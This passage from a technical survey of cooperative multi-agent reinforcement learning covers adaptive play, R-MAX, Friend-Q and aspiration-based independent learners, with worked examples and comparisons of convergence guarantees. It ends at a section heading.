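The agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium for a while. Suppose the tolerance is $10N^{-1/4}$ and the estimates are accurate. Up to $N=16$ the tolerance is at least 5, so the virtual game also rewards the six outcomes worth 5. It stops rewarding them once the agents have tried each of the 27 joint actions 17 times, which takes at least 459 rounds. Agents that had settled on (1, 2, 3) then have no reason to stay there.

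### Young's adaptive play

To choose among the optima, Wang and Sandholm start from adaptive play, which the economist Peyton Young introduced in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). Each agent remembers the last $m$ joint actions and draws $K$ of them at random, without replacement. It treats the frequencies in this sample as its partners' probabilities and plays a best reply, choosing at random if several are equally good. In the virtual game, the expected payoff of action $a_i$ is

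$$EP(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} VG(s,a_i,a_{-i})\,\frac{C(a_{-i})}{K},$$

where $C(a_{-i})$ counts how often the partners' combination $a_{-i}$ appears in the sample. In a game with several states, the agents keep a separate record for each state.

Each agent must sample only part of the record, because agents that use all of it can repeat the same mistake forever. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, shows this in a game with unequal rewards, but it also happens with a shared reward. Suppose two agents earn 10 for choosing different actions and nothing for choosing the same one. They remember three rounds, in which both played 1, then 1, then 2. Each agent thinks its partner will probably play 1, so both play 2. The record is now 1, 2, 2, so both play 1, and they keep choosing the same action as each other in a cycle of four rounds. If each agent drew only one of the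 three rounds, they would sometimes draw rounds with different actions and therefore choose different actions themselves.

Adaptive play also needs the game to be weakly acyclic. This property is defined on a graph of joint actions. An arrow runs from one joint action to another if only one agent changes its action and the new action is a best reply to the others. The game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint action, some path of arrows leads to a joint action with no arrow leaving it. Such a joint action is a strict equilibrium, where any agent that deviates alone does worse. Young proved that adaptive play in a weakly acyclic game settles on a strict equilibrium with probability 1 if the sample is small enough relative to the memory.

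*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) uses a looser definition of "weakly acyclic", in which each step need only improve the moving agent's payoff and the path may end at any deterministic equilibrium. Every common-interest matrix game meets this definition, because each improvement raises the shared reward. The strict version excludes some games with payoff ties. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) proves that simple adaptive rules reach equilibrium in all but a vanishingly small fraction of generic games that have a deterministic equilibrium. This result does not cover virtual games, because generic games have no payoff ties and a virtual game, with only two possible payoffs, has many.

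### How a bias repairs adaptive play

The virtual game for the three-agent example is weakly acyclic, since its optima are strict. Other games have optima that are not. In the start state of Boutilier's game, agent 2's action has no effect, so agent 2 is indifferent between its actions at every optimum. This does no harm, because agent 1 opts in either way. Ties do harm the agents if both are indifferent at once, as in this game:

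| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 10 | 0 |

The virtual game replaces each payoff of 10 with 1. Suppose the agents have played (1, 1) in every round they remember. Either could switch alone without losing anything, so under adaptive play each picks an action at random. A quarter of the time, both switch at once and earn nothing. The game has no strict equilibrium, so adaptive play never settles. If each agent samples one record, it continues to play action 2 a third of the time.

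Wang and Sandholm's biased adaptive play gives the agents a reason to stay. Let $D$ be the set of joint actions that pay 1 in the virtual game. An agent checks two conditions on its sample:

- In every sampled record, the partners played the same combination, and that combination is part of some joint action in $D$.
- At least one sampled record is itself in $D$.

If both conditions hold, the agent repeats its own action from the most recent sampled record in $D$. Otherwise it follows ordinary adaptive play. In the example, agents that remember only (1, 1) now both repeat action 1. If they had settled on (1, 2) or (2, 1), they would stay there too.

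### The theorem and its conditions

Wang and Sandholm prove that $n$ agents running the algorithm converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any common-interest stochastic game if the following conditions hold:

- The memory and sample satisfy $m \ge K(n+2)$.
- The tolerance falls steadily to zero, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log\log N / N}$.
- Exploration is GLIE.

Three agents that sample two records must therefore remember at least ten records. The memory condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In coordination games with two agents that each have two actions, any incomplete sample is enough for adaptive play to settle.

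The proof first assumes that the agents know the correct virtual game. From any joint action with payoff 0, they can then reach an optimum in at most $n$ best replies. The agents switch one at a time to their parts of a chosen optimum. If the next agent to move has an action that gives payoff 1, it takes that action and the agents have reached an optimum. Otherwise all its actions give payoff 0, so its part of the chosen optimum is a best reply. The agents cannot get stuck at a suboptimal strict equilibrium, because deviating from a joint action with payoff 0 never lowers the payoff.

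The agents sample records at random, so there is some chance that their samples lead them along this path. The agent due to move must draw recent records while the others draw older ones that justify keeping their current actions, and the memory must be long enough to hold both. If the chance of settling within $M$ rounds is at least $p > 0$ wherever the agents start, the chance that they are still unsettled after $rM$ rounds is at most $(1-p)^r$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows.

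As exploration fades, this process approaches what it would be without exploration. The agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often, so their estimates improve until every agent has the correct virtual game. They learn values and coordinate at the same time, but the proof can treat coordination as starting once the virtual games are correct.

Here, "with probability 1" should be read to mean that the probability of settled, optimal play tends to one, which is what the argument about fading exploration establishes. The agents must keep trying suboptimal joint actions forever, so they never reach a point after which they play an optimal one in every round.

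Exploring every joint action also requires each agent to explore more than a lone learner would. If each of three agents explores with probability $1/t$ on the $t$-th visit to a state, all three explore together with probability $1/t^3$. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the agents would try some joint actions only finitely often. With $n$ agents exploring independently, each agent's exploration rate can fall no faster than about $t^{-1/n}$. For three agents, this rate is 10 per cent after 1,000 visits and 1 per cent after a million. For ten agents, it is still 25 per cent after a million visits. Multiplying the rate by 0.1 would reduce this to 2.5 per cent, but all ten agents would then explore together ten billion times less often.

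### Extensions to Q-learning and infinite state spaces

*Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007) replaces the learned model with Q-learning over joint actions, so the agents no longer need to estimate transition probabilities. They do need an update that learns optimal values while they explore. This rules out SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Its estimates approach the optimal values only as exploration fades, but the agents need accurate estimates before they can coordinate.

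Melo and Ribeiro's theorem assumes the same error rate as Wang and Sandholm's. This rate is too optimistic for Q-learning when $\gamma$ is above one half. In a game with one state, one joint action and a fixed reward, the $n$-th update with their step size of $1/n$ multiplies the remaining error by $1-(1-\gamma)/n$, so the error shrinks only like $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, about a quarter of the initial error remains after a million updates. Melo and Ribeiro also prove a more general lemma that avoids this problem, provided the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the actual error.

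In their tests, three learners coordinated on an outcome worth 10 in Wang and Sandholm's game within 1,000 rounds. Pairs of learners also learned to swap corners without colliding on 2-by-2 and 3-by-3 grids, in runs of 10,000 and 200,000 steps.

When two of the three agents always played actions 1 and 2, the remaining agent learned to play 3, its best reply, and earned 5. The virtual game can prevent a learner from finding a best reply to partners with fixed policies, although Melo and Ribeiro state that their learners always find one. Suppose the partner in the climbing game always chooses at random. A learner that has discovered all the payoffs builds a virtual game that rewards only both agents playing action 1. It will therefore mostly play action 1, which earns −6.33 on average, although action 3 would earn 1.67. In the three-agent test, the outcome worth 5 presumably looked optimal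 because the fixed partners never let the learner see an outcome worth 10.

Another problem is that agents in an infinite state space may never visit the same state twice, and so have no record of play there. In *Emerging coordination in infinite team Markov games* (2008), Melo and Ribeiro let each agent use the $m$ plays from the nearest states it has visited. If the optimal values change smoothly, nearby states usually have the same optimal joint actions. The agents then coordinate with probability 1 in all but a negligible set of states, such as those on the boundary between regions with different optima. The theorem assumes that the agents already know the optimal values and keep returning to every region of the state space.

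Melo and Ribeiro tested this method on two simulated robots that had to reach opposite corners without crashing. The robots first learned approximate values from 100,000 random steps, then spent 1,000 steps learning to coordinate. In 50-step trials, they earned an average discounted reward of 44.5 in an open room and 55.3 in a corridor. Robots without a coordination mechanism earned 6.9 and 2.0, respectively.

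Agents can also learn approximate values and coordinate at the same time. *Reinforcement learning with function approximation for cooperative navigation tasks* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2008) represents values as weighted sums of fixed features, and *Coordinated learning in multiagent MDPs with infinite state-space* (2010) uses Q-learning that groups similar states. The 2008 theorem guarantees a joint policy that is optimal for the approximate values. If the features give the wrong joint action the highest approximate value, the agents will coordinate on it.

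### What the guarantee costs

Every agent must observe all the others' actions and keep its own table of joint actions. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that this table becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of agents. With seven agents, six actions each and 100 states, an agent stores about 28 million joint-action values, and its learned model adds up to 2.8 billion transition probabilities.

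The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes. The tolerance in every state depends on the least-tried joint action anywhere in the game, so one rarely visited state can delay learning in all the others. Small differences in value also take longer to detect. If the worse equilibria in the three-agent game were worth 9.9 instead of 5, a tolerance of $10N^{-1/4}$ would exclude them only after every joint action had been tried 100 million times. A tolerance of $10N^{-0.4}$ would need 100,000 trials of each. Until then, however, the agents would lose only 0.1 a round by settling on one of these equilibria.

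Wang and Sandholm's *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (2003) gives a time bound for a narrower class of games. Two agents first sample a matrix game until they can reliably identify its equilibria. They then use a version of adaptive play in which each agent draws a new sample of past plays only every $K$ rounds and plays its chosen action $K$ times. Half the time, the sample consists of the $K$ most recent plays. Once the agents have played the same strict equilibrium for $K$ rounds in a row, they play it forever.

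With high probability, the agents reach a nearly optimal equilibrium in a time polynomial in the number of actions, the memory and sample sizes, and the inverses of the error tolerance and failure probability. The result holds even when the agents have different rewards, but only if the game has as many strict equilibria as each agent has actions. The time bound therefore applies to the penalty game, which has three actions per agent and three strict equilibria, but not to the climbing game, which has three actions per agent and only two strict equilibria.

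## Agents that run the same model-based algorithm in step

Optimal adaptive learning has no bound on how long it takes, and its agents must see one another's actions. In 2003 Brafman and Tennenholtz removed both limitations for agents that all observe exactly the same reward. They started with a hypothetical single controller that chooses every agent's action. If the controller's learning algorithm is deterministic, each agent can run its own copy, work out which joint action the controller would choose, and take its own part of that action.

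### R-MAX

The algorithm they copy is R-MAX, from Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002). It builds a model of the rewards and transitions, and treats everything it has not yet learned as ideal. At the start, every joint action in every state appears to pay $R_{\max}$, an upper bound on the reward, and to lead to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

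1. Compute the policy that earns the most over the next $T$ steps according to the model.
2. Follow that policy for $T$ steps, or until a joint action becomes "known" in some state.
3. Record the reward when a joint action is new in a state, and count which states follow it. After $K_1$ tries, mark it as known there and replace the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.

R-MAX always follows the best policy in its model, with no separate rule for exploring. It tries new joint actions because their values in the model are too high. In the climbing game with $R_{\max}=20$, for example, the model gives each untried joint action a payoff of 20. The agents therefore try all nine in turn, for a total reward of −31, and from the tenth round on they play the best one and receive 11 per round. One try of each is enough because a matrix game has no transitions to learn.

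In games with several states, the central result is what Brafman and Tennenholtz call the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and take any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then either the expected average reward over the next $T$ steps is within $\alpha$ of the optimum, or those steps include an unknown joint action with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

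The proof compares each policy's value in the model with its value in the real game. The model value is never lower, so the policy that R-MAX follows has a model value at least as high as the true optimum. The two values can differ only because of paths that include something unknown, and the difference is at most $R_{\max}$ times the probability of such a path. If that probability is small, the policy is nearly optimal in the real game. With $R_{\max}=48$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a policy that falls short of the optimum by more than 0.5 has at least a 1 in 96 chance of trying something unknown. There are only finitely many unknowns, so the agents cannot keep earning poor rewards forever.

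### Why separate copies stay identical

All the agents start with the same model and run the same algorithm, so they compute the same joint action. Each takes its own part of that action, and all of them see the same reward and next state. They therefore make the same update and still have identical models at the next step. No agent needs to see the others' actions, because it has already computed them.

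Ties are the only gap in this argument. If two joint actions look equally good, the agents must choose the same one, which they can do with a shared ordering of joint actions. Garrido-Merchán mentions a shared random seed as an alternative, which would make the agents' random choices identical.

The argument also holds without a model, as long as the algorithm is deterministic. Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021), in *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply it to matrix games with random rewards that all agents see. Their agents first try every joint action in an agreed order. They then choose the one with the highest score, which is its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as they try it more often. Their regret, the total reward they lose by not always playing the best joint action, grows only logarithmically with time, as it would for a single controller.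 *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (2026) extends the idea to games with several states. Its agents run the same deterministic version of Q-learning, which keeps their value tables identical, and they match the learning speed proved for a central controller.

### Six cases with less and less shared knowledge

Brafman and Tennenholtz work through six cases, each of which they reduce to an easier one.

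**A shared ordering of joint actions.** The agents run R-MAX in step from the start, with no preparation.

If the agents share an ordering of themselves and know how many actions each one has, they can write each joint action as a list of numbers. When R-MAX selects (3, 4), the first agent plays its third action and the second plays its fourth. The first agent doesn't need to know what its partner's fourth action is, so the agents don't need the common names for actions that Boutilier's convention requires.

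**Observed actions.** Agents that can see one another's actions work out these facts as they play. Each goes through its actions in order until it returns to the first, which shows the others how many it has. Then each picks an action at random, and the agent with the lower-numbered action comes first. If two agents have three actions each, they pick the same number a third of the time and have to pick again.

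**Known action counts but no ordering of agents.** If the agents cannot see one another's actions, they have to guess the ordering. Each agent draws an ordering at random and runs R-MAX with it for a fixed number of steps, $T'$. After $m$ such trials, every agent returns to the ordering it used in the trial with the highest average reward. They all pick the same trial because they all received the same rewards.

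A wrong guess is harmless in some games. If two agents each list their own action first and R-MAX selects (3, 4), both play action 3. Both models then record the reward under (3, 4) instead of (3, 3), so they stay identical, but the agents only ever try joint actions in which their action numbers match. The optimum of the climbing game is one of these, so they still find it. In a game that rewards only different actions, they never receive a reward.

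Two agents draw the same ordering half the time. Brafman and Tennenholtz divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally between the trials and the play that follows, so the number of trials must satisfy

$$\Big[1-\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big)\Big]^m < \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$ this becomes $0.5125^m < 0.025$. The agents need six trials, since five give 0.035 and six give 0.018. They must then use the chosen ordering for long enough to make up for the poor trials. To keep the fractional loss to $\eta$, more than $2mT'/\eta$ steps are enough, which is 120 times the length of a trial if $\eta=0.1$. If the average reward drops below what they expected from the trial, they switch to the next-best ordering.

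If the agents know only an upper bound on the action counts, they repeat the trials for every possible pair of counts. With at most three actions per agent, there are nine pairs, so six trials become 54.

**An unknown mixing time.** R-MAX needs the mixing time to decide how far ahead to plan. Agents that don't know it assume a value of 1, run the algorithm for as long as that value requires, then assume 2, and so on. They may earn too little while the assumed value is too low. Once it is high enough, they earn close to the optimum, and after polynomially many steps these rewards make up for the early losses. But the procedure never stops raising the assumed value, which eventually becomes so large that planning takes exponentially long.

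### The polynomial-time theorem

The last case gives the main theorem. In any ergodic common-interest stochastic game, two agents that do not see each other's actions can achieve a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time if they share a polynomial bound on their numbers of actions.

The time depends on the mixing time of an optimal policy $\pi$, a measure from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. If $U(s,\pi,t)$ is the expected average reward over $t$ steps from state $s$, and $U(\pi)$ is the long-run average, the mixing time for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $T$ for which

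$$U(s,\pi,t) > U(\pi)-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } t \ge T.$$

Suppose an optimal policy earns 48 on every fourth step, a long-run average of 12. After 35 steps it has collected eight rewards, an average of 10.97. From step 36 onwards the average stays above 11, so the mixing time for $\varepsilon=1$ is 36. No learner can guarantee a near-optimal average sooner.

Ergodicity requires every state to be reachable under any fixed deterministic joint policy, which is a strong condition. Boutilier's game fails it even if the agents return to the start after each round, because they never visit the matching state if agent 1 always opts out. Any game in which the agents can stand still forever also fails it. The 2002 theorem for R-MAX does not require ergodicity, but it uses each policy's value from the worst starting state, so its guarantee is weak if some early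 mistakes are irreversible.

### More than two agents

Brafman and Tennenholtz say that their method extends to $n$ agents. Little changes if the agents share an ordering. According to the paper, agents that have to guess the ordering will very probably all draw the same one within a number of trials polynomial in $n!$, the number of possible orderings.

Independent draws do not support that claim. Whatever one agent draws, each of the other $n-1$ agents matches it with probability $1/n!$, so the chance that all agree is

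$$\left(\frac{1}{n!}\right)^{n-1}.$$

This probability is 1/2 for two agents, 1/36 for three, 1/13,824 for four and about one in 207 million for five. The expected number of trials is $(n!)^{n-1}$, which is not polynomial in $n!$ because the exponent grows with $n$.

However, the agents don't need identical orderings, because each uses its ordering only to find its own place in the list. If all the agents have the same number of actions, their places only need to be different, which happens with probability $n!/n^n$. This is 2/9 for three agents, 9.4 per cent for four and 3.8 per cent for five. With a 5 per cent failure allowance, three agents need 16 trials, whereas they would need 135 if their orderings had to be identical.

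The expected number of trials is then $n^n/n!$, which is less than $n!$ for three or more agents. It is also less than $e^n$, and the game has at least $2^n$ joint actions, so the expected number of trials is polynomial in the size of the game. The paper's conclusion therefore holds, but for a different reason. If some agents have more actions than others, they can order themselves by number of actions and draw places only to break ties, which is at least as likely to succeed.

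### A shortcut for repeated games

Agents in a repeated matrix game can coordinate without R-MAX. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's simplest algorithm, the agents play at random for a fixed number of rounds. Each agent then repeats forever the action it played when the highest reward first appeared. All the agents saw that reward in the same round, so together they repeat the joint action that earned it, even in the penalty game, which has two optimal joint actions.

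With $k$ actions each and one optimal pair, two agents have a $1/k^2$ chance of finding the optimum in any round. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest $k^3$ rounds. For three actions that is 27, and the agents succeed with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{27} \approx 0.96.$$

Ordinary Q-learners succeeded only 16 per cent of the time in the climbing game. Random play earns −3.4 a round on average, so the 27 rounds of random play earn about 390 points fewer than playing the optimum throughout. R-MAX falls only 130 points short of the optimum, because it tries each joint action just once.

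The shortcut assumes that each joint action always gives the same reward. In the partly noisy climbing game, the agents have a 79 per cent chance of seeing the misleading reward of 14 within 27 rounds, after which they play action 2 forever. Their success rate drops to about 21 per cent. R-MAX as published has a similar weakness, because it keeps the reward from the first try of each joint action. If the first time both agents play action 2 yields 14, which happens half the time, R-MAX settles on that joint action, whose average reward is 7. Averaging the rewards over many tries would largely correct this.

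### When the agents see different rewards

Averaging does not help if each agent receives its own noisy version of the reward, a case that optimal adaptive learning handles with its tolerance. Two R-MAX agents in the penalty game may then rate different matches highest, so one plays 1, the other plays 3, and both receive about $k$. They have already recorded a reward for that joint action, so their models don't change and they receive the penalty in every later round. In a game with several states, the agents may also head for different parts of the game. If they can't see one another's actions, they then record their observations under the wrong joint action.

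Chang and colleagues prove that their own algorithm fails in the same way, even when the agents see one another's actions. In their example, one agent rates (2, 1) highest and the other rates (1, 2) highest, so both play action 2. The result, (2, 2), earns 0.6 less per round than the optimum. The poor rewards lower only the rating of (2, 2), which neither agent rated highest, so both keep playing action 2.

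Agents that see one another's actions can use them as signals. In the algorithm from *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023), the agents cycle through an agreed list of joint actions. When an agent is confident that the next joint action is not the best, it refuses to play its part. The others see this and also delete that joint action, so the lists stay identical even though the agents' estimates differ. Regret again grows only logarithmically. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies the same problem when the agents also receive side information about the rewards, and proves that regret grows with the square root of time.

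Wang and Sandholm's 2003 paper describes another such signal. After sampling the game, each agent goes through its partner's actions in order and plays its best reply to each. If the replies show that the agents' lists of equilibria differ, the agents gather more samples and try again.

If the agents see neither one another's actions nor the same rewards, Chang and colleagues have them repeat a fixed schedule of exploration at ever longer intervals. Between these periods, each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest average reward. Regret grows only slightly faster than logarithmically, but Chang and Lu point out that the method needs a single optimum. If there are two, the agents may keep choosing different ones.

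### How the algorithms compare in practice

Bab and Brafman compared R-MAX with optimal adaptive learning and Friend-Q in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (2008). Friend-Q, from Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), applies Q-learning to joint actions. Its update assumes that all agents will choose the best joint action in the next state. Littman's original version has no rule for breaking ties or exploring together.

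All agents in the experiments saw one another's actions. Bab and Brafman therefore tested R-MAX with a shared ordering, and not the longer procedures for agents that have to guess the ordering. They tuned each method by trial and error and ran it 100 times per game.

In the swap game, two agents on a small grid receive a reward of 48 when each stands on its own goal square, and then they return to the start. The quickest route takes four steps and earns 12 per step. The game has 71 states and 11 optimal equilibria, so ties are common. In the object game, the agents must move an object too heavy for either to move alone. They can take it to a near corner in three steps for 27, or to a far corner in eight steps for 80. These routes earn 9 and 10 per step, and only one equilibrium is optimal.

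The table gives the number of runs in which the agents learned an optimal policy when moves always succeeded. A dash marks combinations without a reported result.

| Method | Swap game | Object game |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 62 | – |
| Friend-Q, shared tie-breaking | 49 | 0 |
| Friend-Q, shared tie-breaking, exploring at the same moments | 47 | – |
| Friend-Q, shared tie-breaking, exploring the same joint action | 100 | 100 |
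| Optimal adaptive learning, epsilon-greedy | 26 | 0 |
| Optimal adaptive learning, Boltzmann | 49 | 1 |
| R-MAX | 100 | 100 |

Coordinated exploration made the largest difference. In the object game, Friend-Q agents that had learned to use the near corner could discover the far one only by exploring together for several steps. With the same schedule for reducing exploration, agents that explored separately failed in every run, while agents that always explored the least-tried joint action together succeeded in every run. Results from the swap game show that exploring at the same moments was not enough.

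Shared tie-breaking on its own did not help. Bab and Brafman suggest that agents without it explored more, because they sometimes failed to coordinate early on, and that exact ties were rare later. Optimal adaptive learning also seems to have explored somewhat more because it sampled past play at random. When Bab and Brafman replaced that sampling with shared tie-breaking, only one run in 100 found an optimal policy in the swap game.

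These results do not contradict the theorem for optimal adaptive learning, which holds only in the limit. The runs lasted 10 million steps in the swap game and 30 million in the object game. The failures in the object game were also fairly minor, since agents that took the quickest route to the near corner lost only a tenth of the best possible reward.

R-MAX succeeded with far less data than its theory requires. The proof sets the number of tries at

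$$K_1=\max\left\{\left\lceil \frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil^3,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right\}+1$$

for $N$ states and $k^2$ joint actions. For the swap game with $\varepsilon=1$ and a mixing time of 36, this is more than $10^{17}$. Bab and Brafman used between 50 and 300. Even at 50, trying all 25 joint actions in 71 states takes about 89,000 steps, during which the agents earn little. Designers who know that moves always succeed can set $K_1$ to 1.

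When Bab and Brafman made moves fail 40 per cent of the time in the swap game, only R-MAX reached the optimal average, though the other methods came close. The size of the gap is uncertain because their two reports give different optimal averages. The 2008 paper gives 5.285 per step, while its first version, *An Experimental Study of Different Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gives 6.14.

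R-MAX did worse in a game where two agents on a 3-by-3 grid earned rewards for standing next to each other. They could do this almost anywhere, so exploring the whole grid was wasteful. When moves always succeeded, Friend-Q and optimal adaptive learning with Boltzmann exploration found optimal behaviour sooner because R-MAX kept exploring. In another game with two to five agents, R-MAX earned the most per step, followed by Friend-Q and optimal adaptive learning.

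Brafman co-invented R-MAX, and these games are small enough for R-MAX to explore almost completely, so its success is less informative than that of Friend-Q with coordinated exploration. Friend-Q's results show that a model-free method can do equally well in these games if the agents explore in step.

Bab and Brafman also paired agents that ran different algorithms. When moves were unreliable, an optimal adaptive learning agent paired with a Friend-Q agent earned about 4.7 per step in the swap game, close to the best result for two agents running the same algorithm. In the object game, this mixed pair earned 2.3, while the best same-algorithm pair earned 3.8. Mixed pairs that included an R-MAX agent did much worse in both games, because R-MAX relies on its partner to do its part of each joint action. Bab and Brafman recommend R-MAX when one designer controls all the agents, and Friend-Q when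 the partners' methods are unknown or the game is too large for repeated planning.

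## Independent learners with a guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium

R-MAX agents can coordinate without seeing one another's actions, but only because they know they are a team and run the same algorithm on the same rewards. Independent learners lack this shared knowledge. Distributed Q-learning can still lead them to an optimal equilibrium, but its proof covers only deterministic games. Yongacoglu and colleagues extended the guarantee to games with random transitions, though the reward for each joint action in a state is still fixed. They describe their result as the first of its kind. It builds on an earlier method that reaches an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

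### Holding policies still

Ordinary Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when partners keep changing their policies. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) solve this in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* by having all agents hold their policies fixed for long phases. During a phase, each agent follows one deterministic policy, called its baseline, but picks a random action with a small probability $\rho$ at each step. The partners' behaviour is then stationary, so each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning finds the agent's best reply if the phase is long enough.

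At the end of a phase, each agent checks whether its baseline is a best reply according to its estimates. If so, the agent keeps the baseline. If not, the agent keeps it with probability $\lambda$, called inertia, and otherwise switches to a randomly chosen best reply. The agent then resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

Inertia prevents mismatched agents from both switching actions at once forever. Without it, this could happen in the two-action game with rewards of −5 and 5 for the two matches and −6 for a mismatch. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the probability that exactly one of them switches is 1/2, and they then match.

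Arslan and Yüksel prove that the agents converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 in weakly acyclic games, which include every common-interest game. In the two-action game, however, they converge to the wrong equilibrium half the time. If both agents start by playing 1, they keep playing it. If they start with different actions, they are equally likely to settle on either one, depending on which agent switches first.

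### Adding an aspiration level

Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the phases and give each agent a standard for judging its current policy. They work with costs, which the agents minimise. In terms of rewards, agent $i$ does the following after each phase:

1. It computes a score for its baseline policy $\pi_i$ by adding up its estimated values across all states: $S_i = \sum_s Q_i(s,\pi_i(s))$.
2. It sets its aspiration level at the highest score from the previous $W$ phases, minus a small tolerance $d$.
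3. If its score reaches the aspiration level, it picks a completely random policy with a low probability $g_i$. Otherwise it follows Arslan and Yüksel's rule.
4. If its score falls short, it picks a random policy with a much higher probability $h_i$. Otherwise it follows any update rule the designer likes.

The agents therefore leave poor joint policies quickly and rarely leave good ones. Each agent stores values only for its own actions, and the agents must share only the schedule of phases.

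The score can differ from the value of the current joint policy, because $Q_i$ assumes that the agent will reply optimally from the next step onwards. In the two-action game with a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1 scores 50 when both play 2 and −50 when both play 1. If agent 1 plays 1 and its partner plays 2, the score is $-6 + 0.9 \times 50 = 39$, although repeating that mismatch forever is worth −60. The optimum still has the highest score, and Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that it always does, because an agent's score equals the value of the joint policy when it plays a best reply, and otherwise it loses something in at least one state.

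The agents use recent scores because the estimates are noisy. If an agent remembered its best score forever, one overestimate could set a standard that no policy can meet. But a limited memory lets agents forget an optimum they have not visited recently and become satisfied with something worse, so they must keep experimenting a little even when satisfied.

Phases also give a partner time to respond to an experiment. Suppose both agents play action 2 in the climbing game, which earns 7, and agent 1 tries action 1 for a whole phase. The agents receive −30 in most rounds, but agent 2 learns that its best reply is also action 1. If both agents follow the inertial rule with $\lambda = 1/2$, there is a one-in-four chance that agent 2 switches to action 1 while agent 1 stays with it, and they reach the optimum. When an ordinary Q-learner tries action 1 for a single round, its partner has no time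 to learn the best reply.

### Three theorems

The first theorem covers every common-interest game, including those with unequal rewards. For a failure probability $\varepsilon$ chosen by the designer, suppose the low experimentation rates are small enough compared with the high ones, and the memory and phases are long enough. Then, from some phase onward, the agents' baseline policies are optimal in each phase with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The agents never settle permanently because they continue to experiment.

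The theorem also requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. This is much weaker than Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, and Boutilier's game meets it if the agents return to the start after each round. In addition, $\rho$, $d$ and the tolerance for best replies must be below limits that depend on the game, which is harder to check. In the two-action game, agent 1's possible scores are 50, 39, −50 and −51, so $d$ must be less than 0.5, which is half the smallest gap between scores. Agents that do not know the game cannot calculate this limit.

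In the second theorem, agents follow Arslan and Yüksel's rule whenever they are not experimenting. If the experimentation rates are small enough, the agents reach equilibria in all weakly acyclic games and optimal joint policies in common-interest games. A designer can therefore use the method without knowing which kind of game the agents face.

In the third theorem, each agent has a fixed aspiration level and compares it with the estimated value of its current policy, summed over states. Suppose every optimal joint policy meets every agent's level and no other joint policy meets any agent's level. If satisfied agents keep their policies, their experimentation fades fast enough, and the phases are long enough, the agents settle on one optimal joint policy with probability 1.

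This stronger guarantee requires knowing roughly how good the optimum is. In the climbing game with a discount factor of 0.9, the two equilibria are worth 110 and 70, so any level between them works. At a level of 65, agents may settle on either equilibrium. At 120, they are never satisfied, and if they usually choose best replies, they spend most of their time at equilibria, possibly including the worse one.

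### How much time the agents spend at the optimum

The proof of the first theorem begins with idealised agents that know whether their joint policy is optimal. Let $G$ be the sum of the low experimentation rates, and let

$$K = \prod_i \frac{h_i}{|\Pi_i|},$$

where $|\Pi_i|$ is the number of deterministic policies available to agent $i$. Agents at an optimum leave it only if at least one of them experiments, which has a probability of at most $G$ per phase. From any other joint policy, the agents have at least a probability $K$ of all experimenting at once and picking their parts of an optimum. In the long run, departures from the optimum must balance arrivals. If $\mu$ is the share of phases at an optimum, then $(1-\mu)K \le \mu G$, and so

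$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{G}{G+K}.$$

With two agents, two states and two actions per agent, each agent has $2^2=4$ policies. If the low rate is 0.0001 and the high rate is 0.5, then $G=0.0002$ and $K=(0.5/4)^2=1/64$, and the agents spend at least 98.7 per cent of phases at an optimum.

With ten states, each agent has 1,024 policies and $K$ falls to about 1 in 4.2 million. The same rates then guarantee only 0.12 per cent. To restore the original figure, the designer would have to lower $g_i$ to about 1.5 in a billion.

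$1/K$ also limits how long the search can take. If the agents found the optimum only by guessing together, they would need an average of up to 64 phases with two states and 4.2 million with ten, or 320,000 and 21 billion steps at 5,000 steps per phase. This limit grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas R-MAX has a polynomial bound.

Real agents must also discover the optimum before they can aspire to it. The proof requires a memory long enough that they have almost certainly visited an optimum within it, even if they find one only through rare joint experiments. In the two-state example, that memory is more than 40 billion phases long. These figures apply to the guarantee, but agents can do much better in practice because best replies often lead them towards the optimum.

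Independent learners generally struggle to learn quickly. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that, if a standard complexity conjecture holds, independent learners in games with unequal rewards cannot closely approximate even a weaker kind of equilibrium in polynomial time.

### A two-state simulation

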